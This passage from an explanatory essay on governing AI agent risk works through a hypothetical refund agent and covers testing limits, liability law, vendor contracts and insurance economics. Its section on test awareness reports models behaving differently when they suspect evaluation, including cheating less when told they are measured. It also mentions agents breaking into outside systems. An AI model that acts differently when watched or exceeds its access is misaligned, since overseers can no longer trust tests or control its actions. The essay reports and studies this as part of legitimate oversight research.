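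These were mostly single replies in a chat. An agent's task may involve hundreds of calls to outside software, and letting an untested model make those calls for real could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the outside software instead. When they gave it old records and a copy of the code, a third model could tell its imitations from real work only about half the time, no better than guessing. But the method needs a large store of past conversations like OpenAI's, which a retailer launching its first agent does not have.

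### Models that suspect a test

Simulated testing should be a major advantage of software over cars, because the retailer can simulate three million customers instead of waiting eight years for them. But models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and if a model behaves differently in tests, the trials don't represent how it behaves with real customers.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from standard tests and misclassified only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

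The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in December 2026 that the problem is growing, along with several others. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that let people keep track of these systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some have weakened faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026).

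Models sometimes seem to behave better when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt stated that the environment measured how agents behave. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

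OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in a safety test than in similar real work. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the gaps ran from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. The gaps seem to depend on how the models interpreted the test's purpose. When a model correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When it identified the test as one of resisting malicious instructions, it presumably treated the warning as a trick, and its success rate fell to 22.8%. Telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but also giving them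 a purpose for the test raised or lowered their scores, depending on whether that purpose was the true one.

So a deployer can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from the score, because it doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low. Running more tests doesn't help either. Suppose the retailer runs three million simulated refunds without a serious failure, but the model detects that 99% of them are simulations. At worst, only the other 30,000 show how the agent behaves when it doesn't detect a simulation, and they support an upper limit on the serious failure rate of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

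Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that test awareness could make behavioural tests weaker evidence, and that models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had affected a real choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. cheema objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how the choices changed, or whether they changed for better or worse. A retailer that buys the model from a supplier has even less information about this effect.

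### Scores in place of measurements

Where measurement is this hard, organisations often use a risk matrix instead. Someone rates the likelihood of each harm from 1 to 3 (or 1 to 5), rates its severity on the same scale, and multiplies the two. This resembles the likelihood-times-severity calculation for the refund agent, but the ratings are labels for broad bands rather than real frequencies and dollar amounts.

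The bands can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the retailer's matrix scores likelihood as 1 if the chance of harm is below 10% a year and 3 if it is above 50%. It scores severity as 2 for losses between $10,000 and $100,000 and 3 for anything larger. A 60% chance of losing $12,000 to a batch of wrong refunds scores 3 × 2 = 6, while a 9% chance of losing $5 million to a data breach scores 1 × 3 = 3. The refunds score twice as high, but the expected loss from the breach is $450,000, more than 60 times the $7,200 from the refunds.

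In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox calculated that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten. He also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe harms are rare and frequent ones are mild. Many agents fit this pattern fairly well, because a deployer would soon withdraw one that often caused severe harm.

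The person filling in the matrix may also want a particular score. If a 6 means a month of extra review and a 3 means launching on Monday, a manager with a deadline has a reason to rate the likelihood 1 instead of 2. Without data, she can easily defend either rating without lying.

Banking is a test case for letting organisations measure their own risk when they benefit from a low result. The international Basel II rules required banks to hold capital to absorb losses on their loans, but let them choose how to calculate the amount. The standard approach used fixed weights. The other let a bank use its own model, if its supervisor approved, to estimate each borrower's chance of default, and hold less capital where the estimate was low.

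Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (working paper 2016, *Journal of Finance* 2022). German banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, beginning in 2007, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard weights. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups under the same economic conditions. Without that comparison, the financial crisis during the period might have explained why more borrowers defaulted than the models had forecast.

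In the working paper, the banks' estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the banks' own models had higher default and loss rates than other loans, yet the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky even as their official risk estimates fell. The published version adds that banks with more to gain understated their risks more.

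The banks had long records of past defaults, a clear definition of failure, and supervisors who examined their models, yet their estimates still drifted in the profitable direction. A deployer scoring its own agent usually can't hold less capital by reporting a low probability of harm, so it may have less incentive to underestimate. But it also has far less data to constrain the estimate, a less clear definition of failure, and often nobody outside the firm to check the result.

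### What rough estimates can still do

Defenders of measurement can answer that an inaccurate test can still show which models behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* makes this point about the study by Hsu and Arnesen. The test understated how well the models behaved in real use, but models that scored better in it also tended to behave better outside it. A retailer can't tell from Gray Swan's figures how often attackers will take over its agent, but no plausible error would reverse the order of a model that fell to 2.3% of attacks and one that fell to 94.3%.

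Williams and colleagues also forecast changes better than exact rates. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency had changed by at least half, their simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 cases out of 13. OpenAI's older method, which tests each model on prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted 7 correctly. A developer deciding whether a new version needs more work can use the predicted direction even if the predicted rates are off by a factor of two or more.

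This is a good reply for common failures. If the refund agent wrongly pays one request in 200, the retailer should find about 50 errors in every 10,000 refunds, give or take 14 by chance. If an update doubled the rate, the count would rise to about 100, and anyone checking the log would see the increase within ten days. The requirement to keep and review logs makes this risk measurable, as stated in premise 3.

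The reply is much weaker for rare failures. If the chance of a serious failure doubles from one to two in a million actions, the average wait for such a failure falls from about 33 months to 16. A year without a serious failure would not be unusual at either rate, so a retailer that had such a year could not tell from its log which rate applied.

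## What it means to own an agent's risk

People use "own" for at least four different relationships to a risk, and naming someone on a form establishes only one of them. A retailer that cannot estimate how often its agent will fail badly can still easily name someone to answer for the failure. It then appears to satisfy premise 4 of the bounding claim, that governance requirements assign the risk to an accountable party.

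### Four kinds of ownership

Suppose a fraudster discovers that the refund agent accepts doctored photographs of broken goods. Over a weekend it pays him 40 refunds of $100, and the retailer's system takes the $4,000 from the balance of the independent seller who supplied the goods. Four parties could each own this loss in a different sense:

- The retailer has legal liability if a court would order it to repay the seller.
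- The head of customer service has a named role. The company's risk register lists her as the agent's owner, but she will not have to pay the seller, and nobody may ever ask her what happened.
- The operations director has to account for the loss. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. Here the forum is a board committee that reviews refund losses every month and sets the director's bonus, although his name appears nowhere in the agent's paperwork.
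- A former product manager has moral responsibility. She knew that the agent could not recognise doctored photographs and launched it anyway to meet a deadline. She has since left, and no court, register or committee is likely to reach her.

In a one-person shop, all four would fall on the shopkeeper. They fall to different parties as a firm grows and buys more of its technology from outside. The later premises of the bounding claim require more than the named role, because they assume an owner with the motive and the means to keep the risk low. The "Responsibility Anchor" described earlier comes closer to this, since its holder can reject a risk as well as accept it, but its definition does not require a forum that can question the holder afterwards.

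### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can be morally responsible for everything a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold an operator responsible for a machine because she knows how it behaves and can control it. If the machine departs from its specification, they hold the manufacturer responsible instead. But a learning machine's behaviour comes from its training and experience, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict it. If responsibility requires prediction and control, neither is responsible for the behaviour they couldn't predict. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which no one can be held responsible for some of what the machines do.

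Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers had warned that it might choose wrongly, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he thought using such weapons would be unethical.

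A common reply is that people remain responsible for the decision to use the machine. The retailer did not foresee this fraud, but it knew that its agent was unpredictable and gave it money to pay out. This argument is convincing when the deployer was careless, but less so when the deployer tested the agent and limited its payments, and the failure was one nobody could reasonably have expected. In that case perhaps nobody is to blame, as with ordinary accidents, and the practical question is who compensates the seller. The law can settle that without finding fault, as it does when it makes employers pay for harm their staff cause at work.

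John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that compensation does not satisfy everyone, because people also want to punish somebody for serious harm and may pick a scapegoat when no one deserves punishment. Maximilian Kiener replied more hopefully in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) that a person can take responsibility for harm she is not to blame for. A named-owner requirement could work this way, with the head of customer service agreeing in advance to answer for the agent, but her agreement would mean little if she could not have refused.

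Matthias and Sparrow worried about harm for which nobody is at fault. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson had described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, even if several of them acted badly. The fraud could easily have arisen this way, from contributions that each look minor beside the loss. The developer released a model that was poor at spotting edited images, the system provider added no check of its own, the retailer doubled the refund limit, and a supervisor stopped sampling cases.

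Thompson rejected the two easiest solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He wanted to judge each person by what she contributed and what she knew. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and favoured strict liability, under which a producer pays for the harm its product causes even if it was not careless. Thompson's approach requires reconstructing the whole history of the failure. Strict liability avoids most of that work, but the party that pays may have done nothing wrong.

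### Knowledge and control

Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor proposed in *Locating Fault for AI Harms* (2025) that a party should be held accountable only if it knows of the risk and can control it at the same time. Reed and colleagues applied this condition to the regulation of agents in July 2026 and argued that agents weaken both parts of it. A deployer cannot guard against an error it cannot foresee, and an agent that chooses its own steps may act before anyone can intervene.

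Knowledge is also spread unevenly along the supply chain, as described earlier, and so is control. For the refund agent, the division might look like this:

| Party | What it knows best | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weaknesses that appeared in testing | How the model behaves |
| System provider | How its software connects the model to tools | Filters and built-in checks |
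| Retailer | Its customers, its refund policy and past frauds | Refund limits, and whether the agent runs at all |
| Employee who approves large refunds | The cases on the screen | One refund at a time |

Preventing the fraud requires knowing both that the model misses doctored images and that photographs trigger payments. Reed and colleagues explain that the retailer may never learn of the model's weakness, because suppliers keep such information confidential for commercial reasons and sometimes have not noticed the weakness themselves. A retailer could ask for the information in the contract, but it would have to know what to ask for.

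Agents also make it harder to account, in Bovens's sense, for a failure. A language model asked why it approved a refund will produce a plausible explanation, but Reed and colleagues point out that it may be false. The operations director can therefore tell his committee how much the retailer lost, and perhaps which photographs were fake, but not why the agent accepted them as real.

Reed and colleagues conclude that rules aimed only at deployers make deployers liable for risks "they cannot understand or control". They would still hold the deployer mainly responsible, because it runs the service in which the agent acts, but would give suppliers a share of the responsibility based on what they contribute, know and control.

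The conclusion is too strong for agents whose harm is capped. With the $50,000 daily limit on refunds, the head of customer service knows and can control how much the agent can lose, so she can reasonably accept the risk without understanding why the agent relies on a photograph. If the agent can also edit the customer database, she has no such limit on the harm, and the objection applies in full.

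### What the law assigns

Courts and regulators have mostly refused to let organisations blame their software. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned the chatbot error mentioned earlier, in which the airline's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that customers could book at full price and claim a reduced fare within 90 days. The case went to a British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims. As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, along with the argument that the passenger should have checked another page of the same website, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

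The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence after an automated system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected frauds. It argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority replied that an organisation takes on responsibility when it deploys such a system and uses its output. American law starts from much the same position. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law that treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

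California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the seller sued over the $4,000, the retailer could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the fraud. Even the Air Canada ruling depended on a finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The difficulty about knowledge therefore applies here too, and the seller would have the burden of proof.

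The European Union's revised product liability directive (2024) removes much of that burden for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect without proof of carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect or its causal link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

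The EU's Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. If defective agent software corrupted a recall list, a customer burned by a recalled heater might have a claim against the software's maker, but a seller whose only loss was $4,000 would not. Unless national law removes the defence, a manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

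US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after agents broke into outside systems. Federal hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.

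These tests follow the knowledge-and-control condition fairly closely. A developer that had reason to know of the danger could not avoid liability by failing to investigate, and its liability would depend on safeguards within its power. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the defrauded seller. Dickinson Wright said on 9 November that the bill was still a proposal, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

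A separate proposal, a discussion draft by Senator Mark Warner, would require providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, CyberScoop reported. Someone injured by an agent could then identify its operator, but would still need another law to establish that the operator owed them anything.

### What vendors' contracts assign

While legislators consider making developers answer for agents, developers' contracts place most of the responsibility on customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Customers must also provide oversight suited to the task, set appropriate limits and review what the agents do. Many customers may be unable to carry out that review. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators in September that agents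 often act too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where human review is appropriate. Anthropic promises to defend customers only against outsiders' claims about intellectual property. For other claims, each side's liability to the other excludes lost profits and revenue, and cannot exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the retailer pays $2,000 a month, the most it could recover is $24,000, less than half of what its refund agent could lose in one day. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the limit to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less.

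Meta's commercial terms, in effect since 30 October 2026, make business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* adds that businesses using Meta's customer service agents must also cover Meta's losses and legal fees from claims over that use. Its example is an agent that misstates a refund policy, much as Air Canada's chatbot did. The business could face the customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence. In November, Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reported that OpenAI's terms for similar agents include a release of claims arising from the business's own agent.

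Developers have a reasonable case for some of this. They sell the same model to thousands of firms whose uses they cannot see, and the retailer alone decides whether its agent may pay out $100 or $10,000. A developer that earns $24,000 a year from a customer would not sensibly cover losses of $50,000 a day. The contracts suit failures that result from the retailer's choices, but work much less well when the cause is a weakness in the model that the developer knew about and the retailer could not have discovered.

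These contracts also bind only the parties to them. The independent seller never agreed to the developer's terms and could still sue the developer if the law allowed it, although an indemnity like Meta's might then require the retailer to reimburse the developer. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further and make unenforceable some contract clauses that limit developers' liability, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That bill has not become law either.

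### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also move down to an employee. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over it.

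In the best-known recent case, an Uber test car driving itself at night struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Uber had also earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

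The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its safety culture. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

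Vasquez was partly at fault. She had a working brake pedal, and the board judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force. But she had no say in how the software classified pedestrians or how many people sat in the car. The company paid compensation, while the only person convicted of a crime was Vasquez, who had the least influence over the design.

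The employee who approves refunds above $100 could end up in a similar position. If the retailer's policy makes her the owner of every refund she approves, she will answer for the agent's mistakes even though she cannot change its instructions, see how it weighed the evidence or slow the queue of refunds awaiting her approval.

### When a named owner is more than a name

Much of the legal ownership described here arises independently of governance requirements. Air Canada was liable for its chatbot although nobody had named an owner for it, and the retailer might well have to repay the seller whether or not its risk register was complete. Premise 1 of the bounding claim, that without governance nobody has the job of answering for the risk, is therefore often false for the company as a whole. It is more often true inside the company, where requirements to name an owner have most of their effect.

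Even there, organisations do not always meet the requirement. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reviewed the first year of risk assessments under the country's online safety law and found that many providers had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment, as Reed and colleagues report. Where a name does appear, four facts about the person indicate whether she owns the risk in more than the formal sense:

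- She can refuse the launch, lower the agent's limits or switch it off without asking the people whose targets depend on it.
- She receives the error counts and complaints, and learns when the supplier changes the model.
- Someone outside her team questions her about them and can impose consequences.
- She or the company can pay for the harm, including harm to outsiders such as the seller.

The head of customer service could meet all four conditions for owning the risk of wrong refunds, because the retailer can count and cap them. She would struggle to meet the second condition for a weakness that only the developer knows about, however senior she was.

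Regulators can improve her position by placing requirements on what firms buy. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already does this for outsourced technology. Reed and colleagues explain that regulated firms must ensure that a supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its service and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Reed and colleagues expect agent suppliers to resist making similar promises because unwanted autonomous actions are hard to predict. A small retailer buying a standard product has little power to insist on them unless a regulator requires the same of all its competitors.

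## Whether ownership makes the risk smaller

Premise 5 of the bounding claim is that whoever must answer for an agent's risk has a motive to keep it low. Economists have studied this motive for decades, mostly in connection with accidents. They find it strong when an owner expects to pay for all the harm and can afford to, but many deployers would not pay for all the harm their agents cause, and some would not have enough money to.

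### How liability makes a safeguard worth buying

In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the standard account. Let x be the amount an owner spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and L the loss if one happens. The total expected cost is

x + p(x)L.

Spending more on care raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. An owner who pays for all the harm bears the full total, so the cheapest choice for the owner is also the cheapest for society. An owner who pays for none of the harm pays only for care, x, and therefore saves the most by spending nothing on it.

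Suppose the retailer's refund agent can edit the customer database. Each year there is a 1% chance that it corrupts the contact list for a recalled heater, customers miss the warning, and the resulting fires do $20 million of harm. For $50,000 a year the retailer could buy software that holds any change to a recall contact until the customer confirms it, which would halve the chance. If the retailer has $100 million in assets and must pay for the fires, its expected yearly costs are:

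- without the safeguard, 1% × $20 million = $200,000
- with the safeguard, $50,000 + 0.5% × $20 million = $150,000

The retailer saves $50,000 a year by buying the software. If the victims had no right to compensation, the retailer would pay $50,000 with the software and nothing without it, so it would not buy it.

Liability matters much less for wrong refunds, because the retailer loses its own money. Checking refunds against the order record cut the expected loss in the earlier example from $200 to $80 a day, which is worth $43,800 a year to the retailer regardless of the law.

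The example assumes strict liability. Under the more common negligence rule, the retailer pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that both rules can lead an owner to buy the right safeguards. But under the negligence rule, a retailer that has bought the software owes nothing for the remaining 0.5% chance of a fire, which still costs customers an expected $100,000 a year. The retailer therefore has no financial reason to ask whether the agent needed to edit the database at all. Courts also have trouble judging care they cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, which is Shavell's example. The attention staff give to an agent's log would be just as hard to establish.

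Evidence from driving suggests that liability changes behaviour. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states between 1970 and 1998, when some adopted "no-fault" laws that reduced drivers' liability for accidents. They estimated that these laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

Drivers roughly know what makes driving dangerous, but the retailer may not know p(x). The software is worth its price only if it lowers the yearly chance of a fire by at least a quarter of a percentage point, which means preventing one fire every 400 years on average. The retailer could not confirm a reduction that small from any log. A manager who honestly believed the yearly chance was 0.2% would reject the software, because even removing the risk entirely would save only $40,000 a year, less than the software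 costs.

### Owners who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considered injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. If an owner has assets A, the most it can lose is the smaller of L and A. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) × min(L, A).

An owner with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Similarly, a power company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose no more than $100 million.

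Now suppose a retailer with only $1 million in assets runs the same agent, with the same chance of the same $20 million fire:

| Retailer | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not liable | $0 | $50,000 | No safeguard |
| Liable, with $100 million | $200,000 | $150,000 | Safeguard |
| Liable, with $1 million | $10,000 | $55,000 | No safeguard |

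Skipping the safeguard is cheaper for the small retailer even if it has a named owner, a complete risk register and full legal liability. The safeguard saves money only for a retailer with at least $10 million.

Shavell found the problem less severe under the negligence rule, and the same is true in this example. If a court would treat the software as reasonable care, a retailer that buys it avoids liability instead of only halving the chance of it. The threshold then falls to $5 million, which is still too high for the retailer with $1 million to buy the software.

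When a firm goes bankrupt, its owner loses future profits and perhaps a career, as well as the firm's current assets. This may persuade some small firms to be careful. But a firm can go bankrupt only once, so the penalty stops growing after the harm is large enough to ruin it.

Large companies can also put themselves in the small retailer's position by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. A contract can have a similar effect. If a developer's terms cap its liability to the retailer at $24,000, then apart from protecting its reputation, the developer has no more reason to prevent a $20 million loss to the retailer than a $24,000 one.

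### Harm that nobody traces, and managers who have left

Even a rich owner pays only if someone brings a claim. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) calls an injurer who never reaches court a "disappearing defendant". An agent could easily make its owner one. A customer whose heater catches fire may never learn that the retailer tried to send a warning, let alone that an agent had changed the address.

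If victims would trace the fire to the retailer only one time in four, the expected cost to the retailer with $100 million is $50,000 without the safeguard and $75,000 with it, so it no longer buys the safeguard. A court could restore the incentive by awarding four times the damage in the cases that do reach it. That would work for this retailer because it can pay $80 million, but not for the retailer with $1 million, which is already risking everything it has.

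Logging requirements can help by making harm easier to trace. But an owner that expects to pay for harm that can be traced to it has a reason to keep as few records as it can. A logging rule is therefore more useful if the regulator, rather than the owner, decides what the log must contain.

The company may also have a stronger motive to pay for the safeguard than the manager who decides whether to buy it. Suppose she expects to stay for three years and receives a bonus for keeping costs down. Skipping the safeguard saves her budget $150,000 and raises the chance of a fire during those years from about 1.5% to about 3%. She will most likely leave with the larger bonus before anything happens, as the product manager in the earlier fraud did. Companies can hold back part of a bonus for several years, but managers dislike waiting, and firms compete for managers. In 2025, British regulators cut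 the time the most senior bankers must wait for part of their bonuses from up to eight years to four, partly to help British banks compete.

Damages cannot undo some harms, such as a death, but an owner who expects to pay them still has a reason to prevent those harms. Shavell considers two other remedies for owners with too little money for damages to deter them. Prison can deter these owners, although it is expensive for society. Direct safety rules take effect before the harm, but they work only as well as the regulator can design them. In the heater recall, a rule that no agent may edit safety contacts would protect customers even if the retailer were poor, anonymous or indifferent.

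### What insurance can add

An insurer can pay the $20 million for the small retailer, but whether insurance also makes a fire less likely depends on what the insurer can see.

Suppose the law requires the retailer with $1 million to buy full cover, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. If the insurer can check for the safeguard, the premium is $200,000 without it and $100,000 with it. Even after paying for the safeguard, the retailer saves $50,000. But letting its agent edit recall contacts still costs the retailer $150,000 a year, so it may decide to have an employee make the edits instead. The negligence rule alone does not produce this second effect.

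If the insurer cannot check whether the retailer uses the safeguard, it must charge the same premium either way, and the retailer has no reason to buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance can then increase the risk. A retailer with $15 million would have bought the safeguard to protect its own assets, but with full cover those assets are no longer at risk. Cohen and Dehejia found signs of this effect in the United States, where wider car insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths.

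Insurers can limit the damage by leaving part of each loss with the customer, making cover conditional on certain controls, and sending auditors. Shavell expects insurers to do better with physical safety devices than with behaviour, and the same seems true for agents. An auditor can test in an afternoon whether the payment software rejects a $101 refund, but would find it much harder to tell whether staff read the log carefully in the months between audits.

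Many insurers have been trying to avoid the risk. Older policies often covered AI without mentioning it. The law firm Fenwick describes a market moving to explicit terms, which sometimes cover AI but more often exclude it. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Big I, the American association of independent insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that they define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code. A refund agent built on a language model easily meets that definition.

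The broadest of these exclusions, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. It would remove cover for the heater fires if a court found they arose from the agent. It would make little difference to the seller who lost $4,000 to fraud, because general liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses.

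Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin was seeing a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms. According to Insurance News, the broker Gallagher reported that the exclusions had begun to appear in policies. A filing does not show how many customers have lost cover, since an insurer may apply an exclusion to only some policies.

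An insurance exclusion returns the risk to the deployer. A rich retailer then regains its full motive to be careful, but the retailer with $1 million loses the insurer's checks, and its victims lose their best chance of compensation.

A few specialists sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in Armilla's assessment. The assessment gives the insurer a baseline, but the policy would not pay out if a refund agent kept wrongly approving one request in 200, as it had when it was assessed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines insurance with audits against AIUC-1, the certification standard for agents mentioned earlier. This closely follows Shavell's condition, because the audit lets the insurer observe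 how much care the customer takes. To set the right discount, the company still has to know how much each control reduces losses, and there are few past claims to learn from.

### The nuclear model

Keith reported in *Panel* (2026) that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026 discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, and that one proposal drew on the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed that law in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident and companies would not build reactors without insurance.

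The Act requires the operator of each large reactor to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, whether or not its own plant was involved. The insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the operators' liability. Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

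Cristian Trout argues for applying nuclear-style liability rules to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to insure that liability. He expects insurers to respond by modelling the risks, monitoring developers and lobbying for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers did. He presents this as a supplement to regulation.

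Under the shared layer, a reactor operator may have to pay for a rival's accident, so it wants the rival to be careful. It also understands reactors better than an outside insurer does. A handful of AI developers could plausibly watch one another in the same way, but thousands of retailers running refund agents could not, so the arrangement suits developers better than deployers.

The limit on liability, however, brings back Shavell's problem at a higher level, because once damages pass $16 billion, a worse accident costs the operators no more. Speakers at the panel also said that AI changes too quickly for insurers to price it easily, and that different companies' systems may share the same vulnerabilities. Shared vulnerabilities are especially a problem for a shared fund. Reactor operators can pay for one damaged plant because the others are still earning money. If one flaw affected several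 developers' models at the same time, the companies that were supposed to rescue the fund would be facing claims of their own.

### Personal accountability in British finance

When a regulator fines a company, the shareholders pay, so a manager can treat the fine as somebody else's expense. After the financial crisis, the UK tried to change this with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which it applied to banks in March 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms.

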